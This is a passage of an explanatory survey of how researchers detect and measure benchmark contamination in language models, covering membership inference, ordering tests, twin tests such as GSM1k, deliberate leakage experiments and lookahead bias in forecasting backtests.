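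In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested Min-K% and four similar methods on models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method rates a random text from the training data as more familiar than a random unseen text. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows Min-K%'s results for a model with 12 billion weights, and how many of the seven-word sequences in the unseen texts also occurred in the training data.

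| Kind of text | AUC of Min-K% | Sequences shared with training data |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.517 | 32.5% |
| Physics and mathematics papers, among others (ArXiv) | 0.530 | 39.3% |
| Medical papers | 0.512 | 41.0% |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.495 | 72.8% |
| Computer code | 0.683 | 76.9% |

Except on code, Min-K% was barely better than random guessing. Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. A model typically trains on each text only about once among billions of others, so a single text leaves little trace. New texts also reuse so many old phrases that the boundary between seen and unseen text is blurred.

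Earlier researchers had reported much better results. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the texts those researchers chose, because the unseen texts were more recent than the seen ones. A method could tell the two apart by signs of their date without detecting whether the model remembered either, much as judges of remote viewing could use the dates in the transcripts. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that Min-K% tends to mistake new text for training data if it consists of common words.

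Stronger methods help only somewhat. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) trained many extra models for comparison, which would be far too expensive for a leading system, and its AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had more success by combining the weak signals from many documents. This could show that a whole collection was in the training data, but not whether the model had seen a particular question.

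### The ordering test

Pooling also allows a test with a known rate of false alarms. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. It relies on the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark is often arbitrary. A model that has seen the file may have learned which question follows which, but otherwise there is no reason for it to prefer the published order.

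The researcher joins the questions in their published order, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens, and then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model has not seen the file:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

Suppose the researcher makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns none of them a higher probability than the published order. Then p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. Without leakage, the published order would rank first among the 100 orders one time in a hundred. If four shuffles had been more probable, p would be 0.05.

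With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take 999,999 shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also devised a faster version. It divides the benchmark into sections, compares each section's published order with the average of its shuffles, and tests whether the published order does better overall.

They tested the method on a model with 1.4 billion weights, after planting ten test sets of up to about 1,000 questions in its training data. It easily detected every set that appeared ten or more times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in the four public models they tested.

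A negative result does not rule out contamination. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, the method detects a benchmark only if it entered the training data as a file. It misses paraphrases and questions that entered one at a time, as a Django fix normally would. The method also requires the questions to be in an arbitrary order. If they are sorted by date or subject, a model might assign that order a higher probability because it makes sense, even if it never saw the benchmark.

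### Questions with a piece missing

Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so evaluators ask the model to restore text they have removed. In a common version, they hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. A model can work out the right answer, but it has little basis for guessing the exact wording of a wrong one.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They also hid one word in each question. On average, six models showed signs of having memorized 72.5% of the questions. This figure is probably far too high. The models restored the wrong option word for word only 14.2% of the time, and much of the rest came from the hidden words, which they got right 47.4% of the time. The researchers compare this with a chance rate of 0.002%,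 which assumes that a model that hadn't memorized the question would pick a word at random from the dictionary, but people can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never read.

Hiding parts of new questions as well gives the true rate of lucky guesses. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compared newly generated questions with existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all restored hidden wrong answers much less often in the new questions. This gap is better evidence of leakage than a high score on old questions alone.

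When a model doesn't try to complete a test question, it's hard to tell whether it has seen the question before. For *KMMMU* (2026), a test based on Korean exams, researchers gave three models the first 35% of each question and asked for the rest. The models mostly didn't attempt it. They may not have remembered the questions, or their developers may have trained them not to recite memorized text.

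Another approach is to ask for the same solution several times in separate sessions. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes that a model which has memorised a solution will keep repeating it, while one that reasons will vary its answers. But high confidence can also make a model repeat an answer it has not memorised. *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to continue the sequence 178178178. It will give the same answer every time, even if it has never seen that question.

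### How the traces disappear

All these methods work best when the evaluator presents the test in the same form the model saw. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that Min-K%, averaged across five models, scored 62.3 on the shortest texts and 58.1 on paraphrased versions of them, where 50 is chance.

Translation can hide a leak almost completely. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*) fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU questions, then tested them in English. All four improved, with Mistral rising from 57.7% to 69.0%, but an improved version of Min-K% did no better than chance at detecting that the models had seen the questions.

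Remembered answers may not explain all of the improvement. One of the models, Gemma, began at 22%, worse than guessing among four options, so part of its gain may have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Training another copy on Arabic translations of different questions would have separated the two effects. Even so, the experiment shows that a negative result on the English text can't rule out a leak in another language.

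Detection also depends on how developers train the model. Yax and colleagues fine-tuned a model on seven reasoning puzzles, showing it each one 30 times. When the model learned to predict both the questions and the answers, the questions became suspiciously easy to predict, and their method detected this. When it learned to predict only the answers, as developers often have models do in fine-tuning, it memorised the answers perfectly, but the questions still looked new.

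Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are even harder to check. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods on models that had been exposed to half the questions in each benchmark, using the other half as a comparison. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers, concealed the contamination. Most leading models go through such training, so a clean result from any of these methods is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a test.

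### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It had also used GPT-5 to test whether models remembered that benchmark. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete patch. This partly supplies the comparison missing from its audit, because if GPT-5's hints had caused the "strong" cases, they should have caused just as many with either benchmark. But the difference could also arise because longer patches are harder to reproduce or guess.

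OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, less than five months after making it. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reported an audit that found about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at between 15% and 24%.

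If 30% of the public tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. The best model's score of 80.3% means 587 successes, so it must have passed at least 75 broken tasks. Some of these may accept wrong solutions, and the model may have guessed what others required. The rest deserve the same scrutiny as "edit_only", because a model that inserts two spaces when the instructions say one has probably seen the answer.

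Developers can also leave out tasks they suspect a model has memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version for signs of memorisation before it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. A second score is useful, but a lower one doesn't prove that leakage inflated the first, since the remaining tasks may be harder.

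OpenAI has not named another successor and wants the industry to build new tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents one such test, with 100 new tasks that programmers wrote for 87 open-source projects. Pigott published 24 and kept 76 private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference small enough to be luck. Because the programmers wrote the tasks themselves, a model can't have read the solutions in a project's later code, unless the project happened to make the same change. But outsiders can't check the private tasks for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, and testing a commercial model on them requires sending them to the company that trains it.

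## GSM8K and its newly written twin: measuring what exposure adds to a score

A leaked question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, so proof that a test leaked doesn't show how many points the leak added. To estimate that, researchers either write a new test to match the old one or deliberately leak a test to a model.

The best-known matched pair began with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with 1,319 set aside as a test. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. By 2024 the best models scored over 95%, and many researchers suspected that some models had seen the questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes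 how the data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on a twin test, GSM1k.

### How well the twin matched

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. A second person solved it without seeing the answer, and Scale AI discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The researchers chose 1,205 of these to roughly match the size of GSM8K's answers, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

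To check whether the new problems matched GSM8K's, nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one new, and tried to pick out the new one. They were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the new problems may have differed slightly in style.

Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. But even if GSM1k were a tenth harder, a test with so few people might not have shown it.

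The researchers also tested models trained on text from before GSM8K existed. GPT-2 solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones. These similar scores are hardly evidence that the two sets are equally difficult, because a model that fails almost everything would score about the same on a much harder test.

### Which models dropped

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models. At the usual 5% level, 17 did significantly worse on the new problems and two did significantly better. If the tests were equally hard and no model had an advantage on either, luck would produce one or two significant results in each direction. The table shows some of the results, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores. The last column gives the gap with a different prompt, whose sample problems did not come from GSM8K.

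| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
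| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | 0.1 |

Scores for Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models fell on the new problems at nearly every size, while those of the leading models of the time did not. Even the models whose scores fell could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved half the new problems, almost as many as a Llama model with 25 times as many weights.

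Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost the same on GSM8K, but Llama scored six points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM1k. A harder test should have lowered both models' scores, so difficulty alone does not explain the gap well.

However, Llama's gap fell from 6.2 points to 2.3 with the other prompt. Remembered answers should help with either prompt, so some of the first gap may have come from familiarity with GSM8K's style and format. *Excess Separability* lists this among the explanations that a gap alone can't distinguish from memorisation. It proposes first checking whether superficial features can tell the two sets of questions apart. If they can, the sets were imperfectly matched.

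The probabilities that models gave to the GSM8K test questions also suggest a mixture of causes. Models that gave the questions higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps without giving the questions especially high probabilities. Its developers trained it using a second model that scored each step of its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those scores passed on GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

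Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

### When 80% becomes 72%

Suppose a model gets 80% on 1,000 old questions and 72% on 1,000 new ones. The gap is 8 points, but with other questions of the same kind it would have come out slightly different. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary:

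standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28/1,000) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from 4.3 to 11.7 points. It excludes zero, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. If the gap were only 2 points, the interval would include zero, and the researcher would need roughly 3,000 questions in each set to exclude it.

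The interval doesn't account for a difference in difficulty. Suppose the model has seen none of the questions, and 900 of the 1,000 new ones are as hard as the old ones. It gets 80% of those 900 right, which is 720. If it misses the other 100 because they are too hard or the answer key is wrong, its score on the new set is 72%, and the whole 8-point gap arises without any leakage. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

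GSM1k may be biased in the opposite direction. Scale AI discarded about a third of the draft problems because two people disagreed about the answer, and those problems were probably harder or less clear than the ones it kept. If that made GSM1k easier than GSM8K, the gaps in the table are too small.

The best way to check whether the new test is harder is to give both tests to a model that cannot have seen either but can solve most of the questions. If it also scores 8 points lower on the new test, the new test is harder. GPT-2 could not have seen either test, but it was too weak to solve most of the questions. A model that meets both conditions is now hard to find because GSM8K has spread across the web. *Infini-gram mini* found almost none of GSM8K in two older collections of training text, but found 5.5% of its questions in a web crawl from January 2025.

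### Twin tests in 2026

The GSM1k comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because new models may have been trained on its problems. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish them by June 2025 at the latest, and Scale AI's *gsm1k* is now on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

It has become much easier to show that the original GSM8K test has leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions that weren't in the prompt. Across all runs, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test, with complete questions and answers. The other three reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%.

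The researchers then recalculated ERNIE's score, marking every reproduced question wrong, and it fell from 91.21% to 17.21%. They attribute the difference to leaked questions, but this would be right only if ERNIE could not have solved any of those questions without the leak.

Their figures allow a better comparison. ERNIE got about 92% of the reproduced questions right, and between 86% and 87% of the others. At the lower rate throughout, it would have scored about 86.5% on the whole test instead of 91.21%, which suggests that the leak added closer to five points than 74. This estimate is rough, because ERNIE may also have been trained on the questions it didn't reproduce, and long questions may be harder both to recite and to solve. ERNIE got about 8% of the reproduced questions wrong, although it had written out their answers in another run.

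Researchers now often modify old tasks instead of writing new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment with 89 programming tasks modified to have different requirements or starting code, with tests updated to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the modified tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any in the GSM1k study, but a new requirement can also make a task harder. The comparison again lacks a capable model that has never seen the originals.

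### Leaking a test on purpose

Researchers who train a model themselves can avoid the matching problem by comparing a clean copy with a contaminated one on the same questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports one such experiment, using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. A copy fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six reasoning tests, while a copy fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of those tests averaged 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 61.2%, so a large amount of clean training helped more than the leak.

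On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, the leak raised the model's score from 21.7% to 40%. It still got most of the questions wrong after seeing each one three times. Qwen's original training data are secret, so even the clean copy may have seen some of the tests, and the true effect may be larger. For *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), researchers made clean and contaminated copies of three models. They included Pythia partly because anyone can search its training data for the test.

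In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 34 million and 344 million weights from scratch. To vary how much of the test the models saw, they mixed up to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, into ordinary web text. The test contains 5,000 problems with written solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in all.

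With ten or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as badly as with none. Their scores jumped at around 100 copies. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data, far more than a test would normally occupy by accident. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

That collapse shows that the models were reciting, but the result may not hold for stronger models. These models were too small to solve competition problems even without a leak, scoring at most 0.04% on the reworded versions, so they had no mathematical ability for the leaked solutions to improve.

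A single copy did not affect the score, but it made the test text more predictable to nearly all the models than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training could. That estimate extrapolates from a few small models. Even so, a membership test might detect such a leak when the leak had added nothing to the score.

### Why recited solutions break down

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies of the test, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

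Recitation is fragile because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will recite a 100-token solution correctly 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), but a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. In the experiment, after the largest model had seen 316 copies, the same rise in temperature lowered its accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and about 100% on 400-token solutions.

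Schaeffer and colleagues found that the correct token also becomes easier to predict as the recitation goes on. They describe the model's average surprise at token number t, which is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, as

surprise at token t = E + A × t^(−α)

E is the surprise that remains however long the model recites, A is the size of the extra surprise at the start, and α sets how fast that extra surprise fades. If E is above zero, each token reduces the chance of success by at least a fixed proportion, as in the 99% example. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the total surprise stops growing, and a heavily contaminated model can recite a solution of any length. Raising the temperature has much the same effect as lowering α.

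The researchers call a high temperature a "truth serum", which fits models that can only recite solutions. But a capable model that has memorized only the final number can write its own solution and check it against that number, so some of its advantage might survive at any temperature. A high temperature also lowers the scores of models that never saw the test questions, so a drop is suspicious only if it is much larger than theirs.

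Later training can also hide or reverse the effect of a leak. Contaminated models predicted the MATH test less well after training on more fresh text, because the leaked copies became a smaller share of their training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems improved these predictions in models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and worsened them in models trained on more. The second group learned some mathematics from the practice problems but forgot part of the test. If a model's score falls after this kind of fine-tuning, the earlier score may therefore have depended on memory.

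### LeakScale: each task seen and unseen

Singh's LeakScale experiment removed ability from the comparison by using tasks whose answers nobody could work out. Each task had a code, and a model that had not learned which of four values went with the code could only guess. Singh ran the program with each of the four values and kept a task only if one value passed every hidden check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them. The right value appeared equally often in each position, so a model could not gain by always choosing the first.

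The two adapters, each trained on the answers to a different half of the tasks, answered every task 16 times. For each task, Singh took the accuracy of the adapter that had seen the answer and subtracted the accuracy of the one that had not, then averaged the differences. Both adapters answered the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result, as it could when comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k.

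| Model and language | Unseen | Seen | Effect in points (95% interval) | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming the data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 (2.78–3.66) | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 (5.71–8.68) | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 (9.85–11.47) | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 (2.97–5.56) | 4.09 | 4.51 |

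The effects are clearly real, but the intervals understate how much another run's results could differ. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each row, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

Rewording the tasks in LeakScale made almost no difference, whereas rewording eliminated the gains in Schaeffer's experiment. This is understandable because every version of a LeakScale task kept the same code, and the model only had to connect that code to the value. A reworded arithmetic problem has no such label. LeakScale is therefore good evidence that exposure can raise a score, but weak evidence that a leaked mathematics problem would still help after someone reworded it.

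### Equivalents of test questions in Olmo 3's training data

Soft contamination, in which a model trains on close equivalents of test questions, is harder to measure because someone first has to find those equivalents. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* searched for them in the public training data of Olmo 3, using all of its post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program turned each passage and test question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the search looked for passages whose numbers were close to a question's.

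Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether the closest passages were equivalent to the test question, and a stronger Gemini model checked the ones it accepted. A passage counted as equivalent if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test question, even if the passage's problem was more general. For example, one question in MBPP, a test of basic Python, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different function that does the same thing.

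The researchers found equivalents for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of a set of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data. But false matches could also inflate the figures, because at least 100 passages were checked per question. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated passages would find at least one false equivalent for 63% of questions. For CodeForces, a safer figure is the 28.4% of problems whose closest match was an equivalent. The MBPP result is more secure because about 40% of the close matches the researchers sampled were equivalents.

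Ordinary filters would have missed most of these passages. Several published methods together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces equivalents and 0.57% of the MBPP equivalents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, acknowledges that its own filter won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

### What training on the equivalents did

To measure the effect, the researchers split each test in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or newly made equivalents of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out the reasoning for each answer. They then tested Olmo 3 on both halves and a related test. The table shows the results for MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning, and MBPP.

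| Training | Half it trained on | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | 66.0% (whole test) | – | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: equivalents | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP: none | 46.4% (whole test) | – | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The model improved by more than 20 points on MuSR questions it had never seen, just as much as it did on questions it had seen. It can't have memorized the answers to the unseen questions, but it may have learned how MuSR's puzzles work or copied Claude's way of reasoning about them. A better teacher model produced larger gains, which gives some support to the second explanation. Training on passages that only resembled the questions did not help much.

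The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain spreads to other questions in the same test but not to related tests. The evidence that it doesn't spread to related tests is thin. MuSR's related test is TrueDetective, where Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing would get about 24%. A model scoring so close to chance might not show an improvement even if its reasoning had become somewhat better. HumanEval, the programming test paired with MBPP, is a much fairer comparison, and the score on it rose by nearly 12 points after training on equivalents.

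Results differed again on a third test, ZebraLogic. Training on exact copies raised the score by 11.5 points on the half the model trained on and 6.5 points on the other half, but equivalents barely helped, and one heavily altered set lowered the score. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, an error its developers have since corrected, so it had already seen some of the other half.

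The researchers also tested a smaller amount of MuSR equivalents. They estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given test question, and fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples with four equivalents of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other MuSR questions than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model got worse.

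The dose that the researchers call natural is natural only for MBPP. Simple Python functions are very common, whereas the researchers found no equivalents of MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched. For MuSR, the experiment measures what would happen if such questions were as common as beginners' programming exercises.

These results also show that twin tests can miss the effect of training on a test when it raises both scores. The fine-tuned Olmo 3 would score almost the same on an old and a new half of MuSR, which might suggest that training on the test had made no difference, when it had added more than 20 points to both. GPT-4o's equal scores on GSM8K and GSM1k are good evidence that it did not rely on memorised answers to particular problems. But it may have been trained on thousands of similar problems, which would have raised both scores equally.

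### Learning or leakage?

Such gains arguably count as learning, because the model can do something new. It got far more questions right on the half of MuSR it had not seen. We would say the same of a student who practised on past papers and then did better on a new one. The researchers acknowledge that many developers want models to train on every common kind of task. If a customer needs a function that flattens a nested list, it doesn't matter that the model has already seen a hundred such functions.

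The case for calling them leakage is that people use a model's MuSR score to judge how well it will reason about other things, since few need it to solve MuSR's puzzles. If practice on MuSR raises that score by 20 points and leaves other reasoning unchanged, a buyer comparing two models may choose the one that had more practice over the one that reasons better. The buyer usually can't find out which model had more practice, because the training data are secret and the developer's own filters miss the equivalents.

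Both sides are partly right, because the gains on the two halves have different causes. Training data that contains an equivalent of a test question can also contain that question's solution, so a gain on the half the model trained on may be leakage. The gain on the other half is learning, but it is a mistake to call it a general improvement in reasoning before anyone has checked.

The researchers recommend reporting a second test of the same ability, on which the model already scores well above chance. By that standard, practice on MBPP's equivalents taught Olmo 3 some programming that was useful beyond MBPP. It is still unclear whether practice on MuSR's equivalents helped beyond MuSR, because Olmo 3 was too weak at TrueDetective for the comparison to be conclusive.

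## Forecasts of events that have already happened

Questions about the future seem safe from contamination because nobody can have published the answers yet. But researchers have to wait months or years to score the forecasts, and by then the model may be out of date. Many run a backtest instead. They pick a past date, have the model forecast as if it were that date, and score the forecasts immediately against what happened.

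Investors test trading strategies on old prices in the same way. They call the main danger lookahead bias, which means using information from after the date of the supposed forecast. This information can leak into a backtest of a language model in three ways. The training data may describe the event, a search engine may return pages written after it, or the question may reveal the answer because the tester chose it with hindsight.

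### The Brier score

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (forecast − outcome)², over N questions

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to an event that happens, and chances of 20% and 60% to two events that don't. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.41/3, or about 0.14. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

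### Predicting the unpredictable

A good backtest score could come from skill or from lookahead bias. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) separated the two by asking about events nobody could have foreseen, so any success would point to a leak.

Researchers collected 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, in which companies discussed their results with investors. They gave the opening of each call to Meta's Llama 2, whose training data ran into 2022, and asked what risks the company would face in 2020. The prompt told the model to consider only information up to the date of the call, but 6.8% of the answers mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not exist until February 2020.

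The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers, compared with 2.2% when Sarkar and Vafa repeated the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. Adding "supply chain" to these terms widened the gap between the two years only from 5.8 to 6.9 percentage points, so there is little sign that the leak also affected less obvious risks.

Their second test used 732 US House elections between 2014 and 2022. Llama 2 received biographies of the two leading candidates and had to name the winner. Even in races decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote, it was right 70–80% of the time.

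Economists often treat the winner of such a close race as random, but this assumption is less secure than the assumption that nobody in 2019 could have written "COVID-19". A race can end up close even when one candidate was the favourite, so a good forecaster might do better than 50%. The biographies may also have hinted at the result if someone had updated them after the election, which would be leakage through the prompt rather than the training data.

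Removing names from the text doesn't reliably prevent lookahead bias. When Sarkar and Vafa deleted the company's name from 100 calls, GPT-4 could still identify the company in 70% of them.

These tests can prove that a model uses later knowledge, but a model that passes may still use it. They also don't measure how much the leak would improve the model's score on ordinary questions.

### Before and after the cutoff

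Researchers often compare a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that its training data covered them.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check raises false alarms. They scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability, using only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. They divided each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score after allowing for how well human forecasters did. If the published cutoffs are right, none of the models could have read the outcomes, and they did worse on the later questions because their training data was more out of date by then.

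The check can also miss a real leak. If the earlier questions happened to be harder, a leak could raise the model's score on them just enough to match its score on the later ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores, however many, cannot distinguish leakage from this fading of legitimate knowledge without an outside reference, and they propose two such references.

One sign of leakage is a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while leaked outcomes stop where the training data stops. This test assumes that the published cutoff is correct to within about a month and that nothing else, such as the kind of question, changes abruptly on the same date. The drop also measures the leak only near the cutoff. Correcting the score on older questions requires a further assumption about how the model would have done on them without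 the leak. That assumption failed when Zhang and Stadie checked it on programming tests.

The other reference is a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model under study has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.21 on later ones, so it gets worse by 0.06. The second model goes from 0.18 to 0.22 on the same questions, a change of 0.04 that cannot come from leakage. The estimate of the leak is the difference:

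leakage = (0.21 − 0.15) − (0.22 − 0.18) = 0.02

The adjusted score on the earlier questions is then 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17.

The second model's legitimate knowledge must fade at the same rate as the first's, though the two models don't have to be equally good. A model that forecasts badly throughout has little knowledge to lose, so comparing against it would make the better model's normal fading look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared a Qwen model with the well-matched GPT-5, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead.

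They also planted a leak to test whether they could detect it. They trained two copies of another Qwen model on the same text, mixed with news-style reports about forecasting questions. The reports stated the outcomes for the first copy but omitted them for the second. A single report improved the first copy's Brier score on a question by about 0.01 compared with the second copy's, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063.

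Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot, because the errors are squared. Suppose a model with no memory of an event gives it a 40% chance, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.36. A faint memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the squared error by three-quarters, to 0.09.

The cutoff method found the planted leak at the right date but estimated its size at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the outcomes in the reports were "no". The model learned to favor "no" in general, which lowered its score on later questions and made the drop at the cutoff look larger.

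Zhang and Stadie flagged one commercial forecasting model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its Brier score got worse by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time. Relative to models from other companies, the drop in performance was only 0.034 and not significant. GPT-5.5 may well have seen some outcomes, but the estimate depends too much on the comparison models to justify simply adding 0.078 to its Brier score. The other models they tested showed no significant leakage, though the tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.05.

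### Search results from the future

Forecasting systems usually search the web as well, because forecasts need recent news. In a backtest, researchers often rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude pages published after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filters work.

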